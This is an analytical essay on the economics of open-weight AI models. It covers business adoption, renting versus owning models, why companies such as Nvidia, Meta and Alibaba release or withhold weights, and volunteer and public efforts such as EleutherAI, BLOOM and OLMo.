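| Airbnb | Helps guests and hosts, summarises support cases | Alibaba's Qwen, customised | About 80,000 conversations and 250,000 summaries a day |
| DoorDash | Various jobs, including lower-level work sent to Kimi | Models from several Chinese developers | 25 model families in "non-trivial" use |
| Coinbase | Everyday work by employees | Kimi and GLM | AI spending halved |
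| Ramp and EY | Works on financial documents | Nvidia models, exact version unnamed | No figures |
| WPIC, the online-shop firm | Runs custom applications for online sales | Qwen and Kimi, tuned on its own data | No figures |

Of these results, only Coinbase's measures a benefit. Airbnb's figures show that its models do a lot of work, but not whether travellers get good answers. DoorDash counted a model as non-trivial once it had cost $5,000 to run, so its 25 model families could represent as little as $125,000 of spending. Ramp and EY may have good reasons to tune a model for confidential financial documents, but without a comparison against a rented model, outsiders can't tell how much the tuning helped.

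Airbnb has enough volume to make ownership plausible. If each summary took 5,000 tokens, the summaries alone would use about 37.5 billion tokens a month, nearly the full capacity of the server in the example above. Yet Airbnb runs its customised models on American service providers' machines instead of buying its own, which is consistent with the risk of fixed costs shown in that example.

### The evidence for renting

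Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the year before the House report. In mid-July, according to Fortune, they held the top five places in a ranking of the models that developers used. Neither figure measures open-weight models' share of business use. One download may serve millions of customers or never be used, and the ranking covers what Fortune calls "developer circles", whose members are probably keener to try new models than banks or hospitals are.

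A better measure would be open-weight models' share of all the tokens companies pay for or process, including on models they run themselves. This data is hard to collect because companies don't have to tell anyone when they run downloaded weights. Even the committees, which could request documents, found much of this use hard to track.

The companies that have adopted open-weight models haven't stopped renting. DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, its co-founder Andy Fang said, according to the newsletter Invenew. In the newsletter's view, no Chinese coding product beats Claude Code. Demand for rented models appears strong overall. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. Some of that capacity may go to training, but Anthropic would have little reason to pay for so much if its customers were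 leaving.

A company that runs its own model also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. It has to keep the servers running, watch for security problems, check the model's answers after each change and repeat the tuning when a better base model appears. A company that downloads a model to avoid depending on a supplier can also become dependent on that model. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model embedded in one of its larger systems could take up to six months, although it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

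Licences and politics may also limit what a company can do with a Chinese model. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The House committees want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work done under federal contracts. An American company could avoid these problems by using an American model, but the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have since released models meant for businesses.

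### Who needs a model and who needs a second supplier?

Companies reportedly rushed to sign backup contracts for foreign open-weight models after the June order, but the report relies on one security executive's account, which doesn't establish how many signed or whether they ever used the backup. Most of them could have got through those 18 days by contracting with another American developer.

Few companies need frontier-level capability of their own. The best candidates are companies like Cursor, which mostly sell the model itself, compete with their suppliers, and have enough users to provide training data and steady demand. Even Cursor only tried to reach the frontier in coding, and it started from a model that someone else had spent heavily to train. A defence contractor that wants to search secret software for flaws might also need a very capable model on its own machines, but it would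 be better off adapting released weights, if good enough ones exist, than training a model from scratch.

Companies like Airbnb and DoorDash have large amounts of routine work, which an adapted model below the frontier can do cheaply, and they can rent a better model for the harder tasks. A company with less work, or with work that comes in bursts, is usually better off renting everything.

A company that rents models needs a credible alternative supplier, and the right one depends on what the company fears. In a dispute with a developer, it may be enough to reach the same model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. IBTimes Australia noted that Cursor's users could do this. Cloud access wouldn't have helped against the June order, which applied to the models themselves. A company worried about an order covering every American developer would need a saved copy of an open-weight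 model and somewhere to run it, preferably outside American control if the company is foreign.

The company also has to know that the alternative works. It can send a small part of its real traffic to the second supplier every month, compare the answers and confirm that the supplier has the capacity to take the rest. If one of its systems would take six months to move, as at DoorDash, a company starting from nothing could not finish even with the notice of about eleven weeks that OpenAI gave Cursor.

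## Why do firms and investors pay for models they give away?

Airbnb uses a version of Qwen, a model Alibaba paid to train and then released for free, to answer customers. Airbnb runs it on American providers' machines, so Alibaba may never earn money from this use. Companies keep releasing such models mostly because they sell, or hope to sell, something people need more of once a good model is free.

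### How a free model can pay for itself

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. A model needs chips to run, so giving it away can increase sales of chips and of time in a cloud company's data centres. Phones and advertising are looser complements. A good assistant may lead somebody to buy a particular phone or spend longer in an app that shows adverts.

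Giving a model away pays if:

extra spending on the complement × company's share of that market × its profit margin > cost of the model + profit the company could have made by selling the model

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a free model costs $600 million a year to develop and raises worldwide spending on chips by $2 billion a year. A chip company with 80% of the market and a profit of 60 cents on each dollar of sales earns $960 million a year from that spending. The other two rows each change one number.

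| Case | Profit from extra chip sales | Cost of the model | Profit given up on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company has 80% of the chip market | $960 million | $600 million | None | Gains $360 million |
| Company has 10% of the chip market | $120 million | $600 million | None | Loses $480 million |
| 80% of the market, but customers would have paid for the model | $960 million | $600 million | $500 million | Loses $140 million |

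In the second row the free model creates just as much demand, but competitors get nine-tenths of it. The company needs half the chip market to break even. The third row describes a company whose model is good enough to sell.

A chip seller gains from a free model only if the model leads to new spending on chips. A customer who switches from a rented model to a free one was already using chips, and when several good free models exist, another may add little demand. Releasing a model can also cost much less than it seems, because a company that has already built one for its own products loses little beyond the sales it gives up.

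### Nvidia

Nvidia is closest to the first row because it has "the lion's share of the AI hardware market", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. It has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and says nobody has contributed more. Its commercial reason, according to PetaPixel's *Nvidia Goes All-In on Open AI Models* (2026), is that demand for its chips rises as models become easier to get.

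Open models may also help Nvidia by bringing it thousands of smaller customers that run downloaded models. These companies have much less power to bargain or switch suppliers than a few giant laboratories do. Anthropic, for example, has turned to another supplier by buying millions of chips from Google.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face was taking in about $150 million a year, so the price was roughly 86 times its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says $12.9B Is What It Took To Close The Deal*. The website's own profits make that price very hard to justify, but Nvidia was worth about $5.5 trillion at the time, so the purchase would pay for itself if it made the rest of Nvidia a quarter of one per cent more valuable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there had been other bidders. If one of them sold competing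 chips or cloud services, Nvidia may also have been paying to keep the site from a competitor.

Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia probably has little reason to break this promise while most customers choose its chips anyway. It would have more reason if a competitor's chips became popular, and it could then favour its own in small ways, such as default settings, without formally breaking its word. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, but Huang says Delangue approached him about a sale.

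Nvidia's support for sovereign AI follows the same logic. Huang has argued that open models "enable sovereignty" and let every country build its own AI. A government that starts from a free model avoids most of the cost of training, which leaves it more money for data centres, many of which run on Nvidia chips. Huang may believe everything he says about sovereignty, but his argument and his commercial interest favour the same policy, so we can't tell from his conduct so far which matters more to him. A better test would be whether Nvidia backs a national project that runs on another company's chips.

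In July 2026 Nvidia and other organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* lists Microsoft, IBM and Dell among the signatories, and all three sell computing equipment or cloud services. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, two non-profits that have championed open software for decades, also signed. Neither sells chips, so commercial interest doesn't explain the whole coalition.

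### Tencent, Xiaomi and the limits of the argument

Tencent and Xiaomi have both published the weights of some of their models, Hunyuan and MiMo, and neither company depends on selling access to a model. Tencent runs the Chinese messaging app WeChat and makes most of its money from games, advertising and payments. Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and cars.

Phone and app companies build models because a phone with a capable assistant is worth more, as is an app that can answer questions or sort adverts better. But Xiaomi would get that benefit even if nobody else could download its model, MiMo. Publishing the weights helps only if outsiders improve the model, engineers want to work for a company that publishes, or a free alternative stops another developer from charging Xiaomi a high price. Those gains are probably real but small, and a company could decide at any time that they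 no longer justify publishing.

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta, which makes its money from advertising, released its first Llama model in February 2023. According to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the next year that Meta didn't rely on selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". Meta was building Llama for its own apps anyway, so it gave up almost nothing by publishing it, and it gained influence over how other companies built AI.

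By July 2025 Zuckerberg was less sure about releasing models openly. He cited safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be "rigorous" about what it released, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, by Griffin and Wagner, gives a more commercial account, in which Meta hired a new research team and began to favour models it could keep private and charge for. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Apart from selected partners in a private preview, people could use the model only through Meta's own products. Fortune (2026) considered this even more closed than competitors' paid models.

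Four months later Meta changed direction again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued against letting a few institutions control powerful AI. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Published a 6,500-Word Essay on AI* connects the timing to a collapse in Meta's free cash flow and investors' growing impatience with its spending. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company struggling to sell its model loses less by publishing it.

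Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, although in Meta's own results it trails Kimi K3 on a coding test. Three days earlier, Anews reported, Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, but it did not release the weights of either.

Safety work may explain the 66-day delay between promise and release. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it can't supervise people who run the model on their own machines, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Safety and profit are both reasons to hold back the strongest model, so the order of the releases doesn't show which mattered more to Meta.

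However, Meta's plans for making money have changed since 2024. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg says Meta will offer free AI to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want more. Once Meta sells access, publishing its best model does undercut its revenue. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI already sell access to Muse Spark Open. They could do the same with Wonder if they had the weights.

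Meta's open models can benefit their users as well as Meta. A hospital that runs Muse Spark Open on its own computers, for example, gains a useful tool and keeps its data private. One critic therefore overstated the case in telling Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its AI systems, even fully open ones. But the critic is right that users would depend on Meta, which alone decides which models it releases and when, and has changed its mind twice in about a year.

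### Companies that sell only models

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and the American start-up Reflection have no chip business or social network to support them. Since the model is their product, they seem to have the most to lose by giving it away.

A follower's sales may be small to begin with, however. With a closed model, an unfamiliar company would have to persuade customers to pay for something slightly worse than the leading product. If it publishes the weights, developers can try the model at no risk and tell others about it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says that developers around the world now use Chinese open models as a benchmark and that foreign institutions study them (People's Daily Online, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). This kind of reputation may also help a start-up that can't match OpenAI's salaries to recruit researchers,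 since they can show their work publicly.

Open weights also let Chinese developers reach customers abroad who would never send their data to a server in China. These customers can run the model themselves or pay an American hosting company to run it.

The developer still has to earn money. People's Daily Online lists paid hosting, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning as the usual sources of income. Hosting is a promising business because the best open models are so large that few customers own machines that can run them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

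But customers who need a host don't have to choose the developer, because any cloud company can download the weights and offer the same model without having paid to train it. This competition may be one reason DeepSeek keeps cutting its prices, as it did again in October, according to PYMNTS. The developer's main defence is a licence that lets students use the model for free but makes large commercial users negotiate separate, paid terms. Moonshot's agreement with Cursor shows that a published model can still lead to a commercial deal.

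Mistral and Reflection can appeal to customers who don't want a Chinese model. Mistral can also appeal to customers, such as the French government, who want to avoid American suppliers. Reflection launched its open model with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Cloud companies gain most easily from such a launch because they can rent out machines to run a model that somebody else paid to develop.

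Chinese developers have official encouragement as well. In November 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised open models for giving developing countries cheap access to frontier capabilities, and cited a ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads. Such praise doesn't cover the cost of chips, but a Chinese start-up has good reason to want the party's approval. The encouragement may not last, because Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing the best models.

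### What investors buy

Until these companies make a profit, investors cover their losses. Many of these investors are buying a small chance of owning part of a huge market, so they can sensibly fund a follower that they expect to fail. A stake in a company valued at $10 billion breaks even on average if the company has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming worth $500 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. A careful investor would want better odds, because this calculation leaves out the years of waiting and the new shares that the company will issue in that time.

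Others want a hedge, an investment that protects them if something else goes wrong. In September 2025 Mistral announced that it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, which makes chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion of that for about 11% of the company. The two also agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and research. ASML gains when anyone trains models, because training requires chips. The stake also gives it some influence over a European supplier, which would be useful if American companies became less willing or able to serve it.

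Investors may also hope that a larger company will buy the start-up. In 2023, investors including Nvidia paid $235 million for about 5% of Hugging Face, valuing it at $4.5 billion. Three years later, Nvidia agreed to buy the company at a price that would make the same 5% worth about $675 million, nearly three times as much, if Hugging Face had issued no new shares in between. The investors could profit even if Hugging Face made little money itself, as long as a company with a complement to sell wanted to buy it.

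Hugging Face has 18 million users, which makes it a more obvious acquisition target than a follower whose models anyone can download. Moonshot, for example, has already published the weights of Kimi K3, so a buyer would be paying for the people who can make the next model, and they may leave. Cursor's maker could offer SpaceX a popular product and many paying users as well as a model.

### Alibaba keeps its best model

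Alibaba should gain from free models because it has a large cloud business. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described small models on people's own devices and large models in the cloud as complements, since developers who start with a free Qwen model later need cloud computing for their finished products. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times, and Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family there.

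Yet Alibaba has treated its largest models, which carry the name Max, quite differently from the rest.

| Date | Model | How customers could use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | Alibaba's chat service and cloud | Kept |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba's cloud | Kept |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba's cloud | Kept |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's cloud, at $2 per million tokens of input and $6 of output | Published on 12–13 August |
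| 11 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max Preview | Subscription only | Kept |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba's cloud, at $1.50 and $4.50 | Kept, with smaller open models promised |

华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* shows that Alibaba kept its Max models closed in 2024 and early 2025 while publishing smaller ones. That was before the release of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, which Jordamøn treats as the start of the company's retreat from openness. The open release of August 2026 was therefore the exception, and in November Alibaba went back to its usual practice.

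The November preview of Qwen4-Max by itself is weak evidence that Alibaba will withhold the full weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* reported that Alibaba also offered Qwen3.8-Max as a subscription preview in July, a few weeks before it published the weights. Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (2026) describes a similar trial for Qwen4-Max, due to end on 25 November. The terms of the final release are stronger evidence. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba began selling the final version by the token on 16 November and promised only "open-weight, smaller-scale models" for download. It could still publish the full weights later.

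Competition may explain the exception in August. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 only two weeks earlier, so customers who wanted a huge Chinese model could already get one for free, and Alibaba had less to gain by withholding its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba has withheld Qwen4-Max even though Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Free weights serve that goal only if the people who use them rent Alibaba's machines, and Airbnb, for example, uses American providers instead. Alibaba therefore pays for the model while other companies get much of the extra demand it creates. It was already taking precautions against this in August. It published Qwen3.8-Max under its own commercial licence and added features to the paid version that the download lacked, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*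 (2026). By withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max, it can keep all the paid hosting of that model for itself.

So far Alibaba hasn't used this position to charge more. Qwen4-Max costs 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max did at launch. It uses about 25% fewer weights for each token, so the lower price roughly matches the lower cost of running it. Free models of similar quality probably limit what Alibaba can charge.

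Safety may also have played a part. Alibaba said it had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models, amid worries that people could use open-weight models for hacking (Qatar Day, *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities*, 2026). But the commercial explanation fits better, since Alibaba was already withholding its Max models in 2024, when they could do far less harm.

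### When does a developer stop giving its best model away?

The decisions at Meta and Alibaba suggest that a company stops giving away its best model when customers will pay for it, or when other companies earn most of the money from running it. The company can still publish other models. Meta still releases an older model and Alibaba promises smaller ones, which keep outside developers interested without competing directly with the product on sale.

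Nvidia has less reason to stop releasing open models, because it earns money from the chips no matter who runs them. That could change if most users ran open models on other companies' chips. Moonshot was still publishing its largest model in November 2026, but its position is less stable than Nvidia's. If Kimi becomes good enough that companies would pay for it without first seeing the weights, Moonshot will give up more revenue with each release, and investors who have waited years for a profit are likely to object.

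The best free models therefore tend to come from developers who are still trying to catch up, and who have less reason to publish once they succeed. But each time one of them stops releasing its best model, the next developer trying to catch up has a better chance of winning attention by staying open.

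## Why do researchers, developers and volunteers rebuild what already exists?

In July 2020 a few programmers on Discord, a chat service, set out to build a free copy of GPT-3. They had no chip, cloud or advertising business that a free model could help. Few of them came from academic machine learning. The group, which soon called itself EleutherAI, recalls that "we didn't actually expect to get very far" (EleutherAI, 2021).

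Hobbyists, academics, charities and public laboratories have kept rebuilding models ever since. Their goals vary widely, and downloading a company's model would now meet several of them.

### What they want from it

Some want to check other people's claims. Test scores can depend heavily on how answers are graded. When EleutherAI ran MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, it could grade either the letter the model favoured or the full text of the answer. Grading the text raised the score about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion. Claims about training are harder to check, because somebody may have to train a model again. In early 2022 several papers reported that deleting duplicate passages from the training text improved a model, but EleutherAI complained that none of the researchers had released a model to show it.

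Others want to study a model's internals. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some important safety research requires access to a model's weights, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Still others want to run a model on their own machine, where nobody else can read what they type.

Many join to learn or to get noticed. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found EleutherAI when he was bored and spent the next month collecting and cleaning data. Shivanshu Purohit credits friends he made there with helping him find his first stable job. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe people with no research experience who were leading projects within weeks.

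Finally, some rebuild AI because they believe it shouldn't belong to a few companies. The researcher Naomi Saphra, in EleutherAI's *Community Spotlight*, says society must choose between one company's monopoly and public open-source models. This leaves out competition among a handful of companies, which is closer to what exists today, though a handful could shut researchers out as effectively as one.

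| Motive | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Checking a claim about training | Training data and code, sometimes a new training run |
| Studying how a finished model works | Weights |
| Studying how a model learns | Copies of the weights saved throughout training |
| Using a model privately | Weights |
| Learning to train models | A training run, which can be small |
| Gaining a reputation | Work that other experts can see |
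| Keeping AI out of a few companies' hands | Somebody else who can go on producing good models |

In 2020, even people who needed only a model's weights had to train their own, because nobody had published a model as large as GPT-3. Today they can start from Qwen or Kimi. The strongest remaining reasons to train from scratch are to know exactly what went into a model and to avoid depending on companies that may stop publishing.

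### Why work for nothing?

Economists met a similar puzzle in free software. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would give their work away. They doubted that altruism explained much, since many of the beneficiaries were large companies and programmers had no obvious reason to be kinder than people in other industries. In their account, a programmer joins a project if:

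pay + own use of the result + future career gains and recognition > value of the time spent

Contributors are often unpaid, so other rewards have to make up for it. Lerner and Tirole group career gains and recognition together as a "signalling incentive", because both depend on showing talent to other people. The incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort affects the result, and when the result is evidence of the person's ability. Open code does well on all three, because an employer can see who wrote which part, whether it worked and how hard the problem was. A commercial program usually hides this information.

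They looked at three projects, including Apache, the program that ran more than half of the world's publicly visible web servers by 1999. Its founders were mostly system administrators fixing problems they had at work. Apache's design let a programmer change one part without disturbing the rest. Several contributors later took jobs at companies such as IBM. Hann and colleagues later studied contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Making more contributions didn't raise a programmer's wages, but a higher rank in the Apache organisation was associated with wages 13% to 27% higher. This fits the signalling account, although some who rose may have had talents that employers would have noticed anyway.

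Large models are harder for volunteers to rebuild than software like Apache because the main requirement is computing power rather than time. An Apache volunteer needed a computer and some free evenings, but training a model like GPT-3 takes hundreds of chips for weeks or months, which no volunteer can pay for alone. Somebody has to sponsor the work, and the project then depends on what the sponsor wants.

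The work is also harder to divide. Volunteers can gather text, write tests and improve training software separately, much as they did for Apache. But the main training run is one long job that a few specialists have to look after. During EleutherAI's largest run, the team more than once forgot to move saved copies of the model to other storage, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

Lerner and Tirole expected volunteers to neglect dull tasks such as documentation, because those tasks impress nobody. EleutherAI had the same trouble with debugging and data collection. It also lost many volunteers to paid jobs, because their work had shown employers what they could do. EleutherAI says it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free.

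### How far volunteers got

The volunteers at EleutherAI began with chips lent by Google's programme for researchers. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training text, so they assembled their own, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, and announced it on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, would supply the chips for a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

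No money changed hands, but CoreWeave stood to benefit because a free model gives people a reason to rent chips. Nvidia gives models away for the same reason. CoreWeave and a partner offered the 20-billion-weight model GPT-NeoX-20B through their own online service a week before anyone could download it.

Two of the group's early models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, sat on hard drives for months because the volunteers thought of them as practice. After their release in March 2021, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. A six-billion-weight model, GPT-J, followed in June. A worldwide chip shortage delayed GPT-NeoX-20B until February 2022. It was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth.

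By then the organisation had nearly collapsed. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had left to start Conjecture, an AI safety company. Two other central members had joined OpenAI, and Stability AI had hired most of those who worked on images. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 so that it could pay people. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

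EleutherAI's conduct fits its stated aims fairly well. It had said from the start that it was building large models in order to study them, and once others were publishing larger ones, it mostly stopped competing on size. Its next major release was Pythia, a set of models with between 19 million and 13 billion weights, designed for research on how a model changes during training. Two papers cited Pythia within a week. EleutherAI had earlier offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. Pythia's smaller models are easier to run and compare, which may be why researchers used them.

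### Did EleutherAI hold back?

One participant reportedly gave another reason in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, saying that the group stopped at 20 billion weights partly because it didn't want to speed up the field.

The remark is plausible but hard to test, because EleutherAI had several other reasons to stop. In January 2021 it had agreed to train a model of GPT-3's size, and that July it said its software could handle 175 billion weights and "just needed the hardware to be ready". In its own history, EleutherAI attributes the decision to the chip shortage and the loss of its leaders, and adds that larger models from other groups had made its own less necessary. A wish for restraint may have made the decision easier, but its effect would be easier to judge in a group that had enough chips and staff to continue.

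There is firmer evidence that EleutherAI thought some things should stay private. When explaining why it released models, it said it would not publish one of unprecedented size, such as a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy said in a later interview that the group had found at least two advances before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step, and the group published that later. Outsiders can't easily check who had the idea first, but the claim shows that an open community can have a policy of not publishing everything.

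EleutherAI's main argument for releasing a GPT-3-like model was that more than 99% of the damage had occurred when OpenAI published its paper. Rich companies and governments then knew that a simple design worked if they made it big enough, so withholding the weights wouldn't stop them. Cottier's later finding about the importance of publicity supports this for Google and DeepMind. EleutherAI went further and argued that if volunteers with donated chips could build such a model, almost anyone could. But the model the volunteers then built was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Weights were still very useful to people without much money, including both careful researchers and careless users.

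### BLOOM and the public supercomputer

BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. The final run used 384 chips for nearly four months, about six times as much chip time as training GPT-NeoX-20B took. The French state contributed compute worth roughly €3 million.

More than a thousand researchers took part in BLOOM, and they trained the model on 46 human languages, whereas EleutherAI's models worked mainly in English. This made BLOOM more original than its size suggests. It also had to be better organised than EleutherAI. Participants needed an invitation to BLOOM's chat server, while anyone could join EleutherAI's and read almost everything. Stella Biderman, who led much of EleutherAI's research, also worked on BLOOM and met people there who later became important contributors to EleutherAI.

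BLOOM shows that a loose community can train a model of GPT-3's size when a state pays for the computing. But it came out 26 months after GPT-3, and the French grant paid for only one run of that size, not the further runs needed to keep up with the companies.

### Three newer ways to rebuild

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, trains fully open models from scratch under the name OLMo. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to recreate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, because DeepSeek had published the weights and described its method but did not release the training data. Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, has tried to train models on chips scattered around the world, so that developers wouldn't need one huge data centre.

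| Model | Compute | Main funding | Starting point | Result and distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights (November 2025) | Up to 1,024 chips, costing just under $3 million | Ai2, with US government and Nvidia support | From scratch | Close to Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size, which was seven months older and itself below the frontier |
| OpenR1-Distill, 7 billion weights (May 2025) | 512 chips to generate an earlier set of examples | Hugging Face | A Qwen model and R1's outputs | About level with DeepSeek's own small distilled model, far below R1 |
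| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion weights (November 2024) | Up to 112 chips on three continents | Venture capital and donated compute | From scratch | At best level with Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023 |
| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion weights (November 2025) | 512 chips in one cluster | Venture capital | A base model from Zhipu | Strong for its size in mathematics and coding, but below the best closed models |

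OLMo 3 is the most useful of these for checking how a model was made, because Ai2 published the data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Training it cost perhaps a hundredth as much as training a leading system, though that excludes salaries and much of the experimentation. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a project led by Ai2 another $152 million in money and equipment, which could pay for much larger models but has to last five years.

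Open-R1 planned to copy R1's smaller models, then its reinforcement learning, and finally the whole process from a base model. By May 2025 it had finished the first step and published 350,000 worked examples that R1 had generated. This work confirmed DeepSeek's claim that R1's outputs could teach a small model to reason, but it couldn't confirm that DeepSeek had trained R1 itself in the way the company described.

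Prime Intellect's first model showed that distributed training works at a modest scale. Chips far apart normally lose time waiting for one another, because ordinary training makes them exchange updates at every step. By letting each site work alone for many steps before combining results, Prime Intellect kept most of the speed of a single cluster. But it used 112 chips, about a ninth as many as Ai2. The company trained its strongest model, INTELLECT-3, more conventionally, on a single rented cluster and starting from a Chinese company's weights. It still develops tools for distributed training.

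None of the three was near the frontier, although being fully open doesn't by itself make a model worse. The difference in money is enough to explain most of the gap, and lack of attention may widen it. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, observe that academic and non-profit models usually get less notice and use than large corporate ones. If Lerner and Tirole are right that contributors prefer projects with an audience, this lack of attention also makes it harder to attract new contributors.

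### Public laboratories

The US Department of Energy has some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its nuclear-weapons laboratories hold some of the data it would least want to send to a company's server. These laboratories clearly need to run models privately, but they don't always have to build their own. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three weapons laboratories. That arrangement can keep secret data inside the laboratories.

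Scientists using OpenAI's model can't find out what the company trained it on. A physicist who asks a model to predict the result of an experiment needs to know whether that result was already in its training text. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has worked on its own family of science models, AuroraGPT, whose training data its researchers can choose and record. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for training scientific models on federal data, an effort called the Genesis Mission.

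The department's machines have also helped outsiders. EleutherAI worked with other groups on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which gave the volunteers access to chips they could not have afforded. Oak Ridge researchers have in turn used EleutherAI's training software, which they could inspect and alter.

European public computing centres have also supported many models, often for a particular language. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list projects for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, but find that splitting the compute among so many projects left none with enough for a frontier model. European groups have since moved towards joint models covering many languages. A specialised Finnish model may still have been worth building, since Finland's researchers cared more about having a model that was good at Finnish than about beating OpenAI.

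### Do the tools matter more than the models?

EleutherAI's record suggests that these communities contribute more through shared data and tools than through their finished models. Its model GPT-NeoX-20B lost its lead within months, but Tan and colleagues report that its testing software, the Evaluation Harness, was still an industry standard in 2026. The Israeli company AI21 Labs privately confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, on the Pile, a text dataset collected by EleutherAI's volunteers, who couldn't afford to match GPT-3 themselves.

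A good recipe can also get unexpected abilities out of weights that someone else has released. In July 2021 OpenAI published some image models, believing that they could generate only a fixed set of categories. Six days later a member of EleutherAI combined them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, to generate pictures from free-form text. The results were clearly worse than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's own text-to-image system, but the method saved at least tens of thousands of hours of chip time.

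Shared data also helped groups build image models. LAION, a German non-profit, gathered billions of captioned pictures, which other groups used to train Stable Diffusion and open copies of CLIP. Tan and colleagues say that such community models matched or beat similar closed ones when they came out. One co-author, Jenia Jitsev, works with LAION, so they aren't entirely neutral. But image models were much cheaper to train than the largest language models, so volunteers could plausibly get closer to the frontier.

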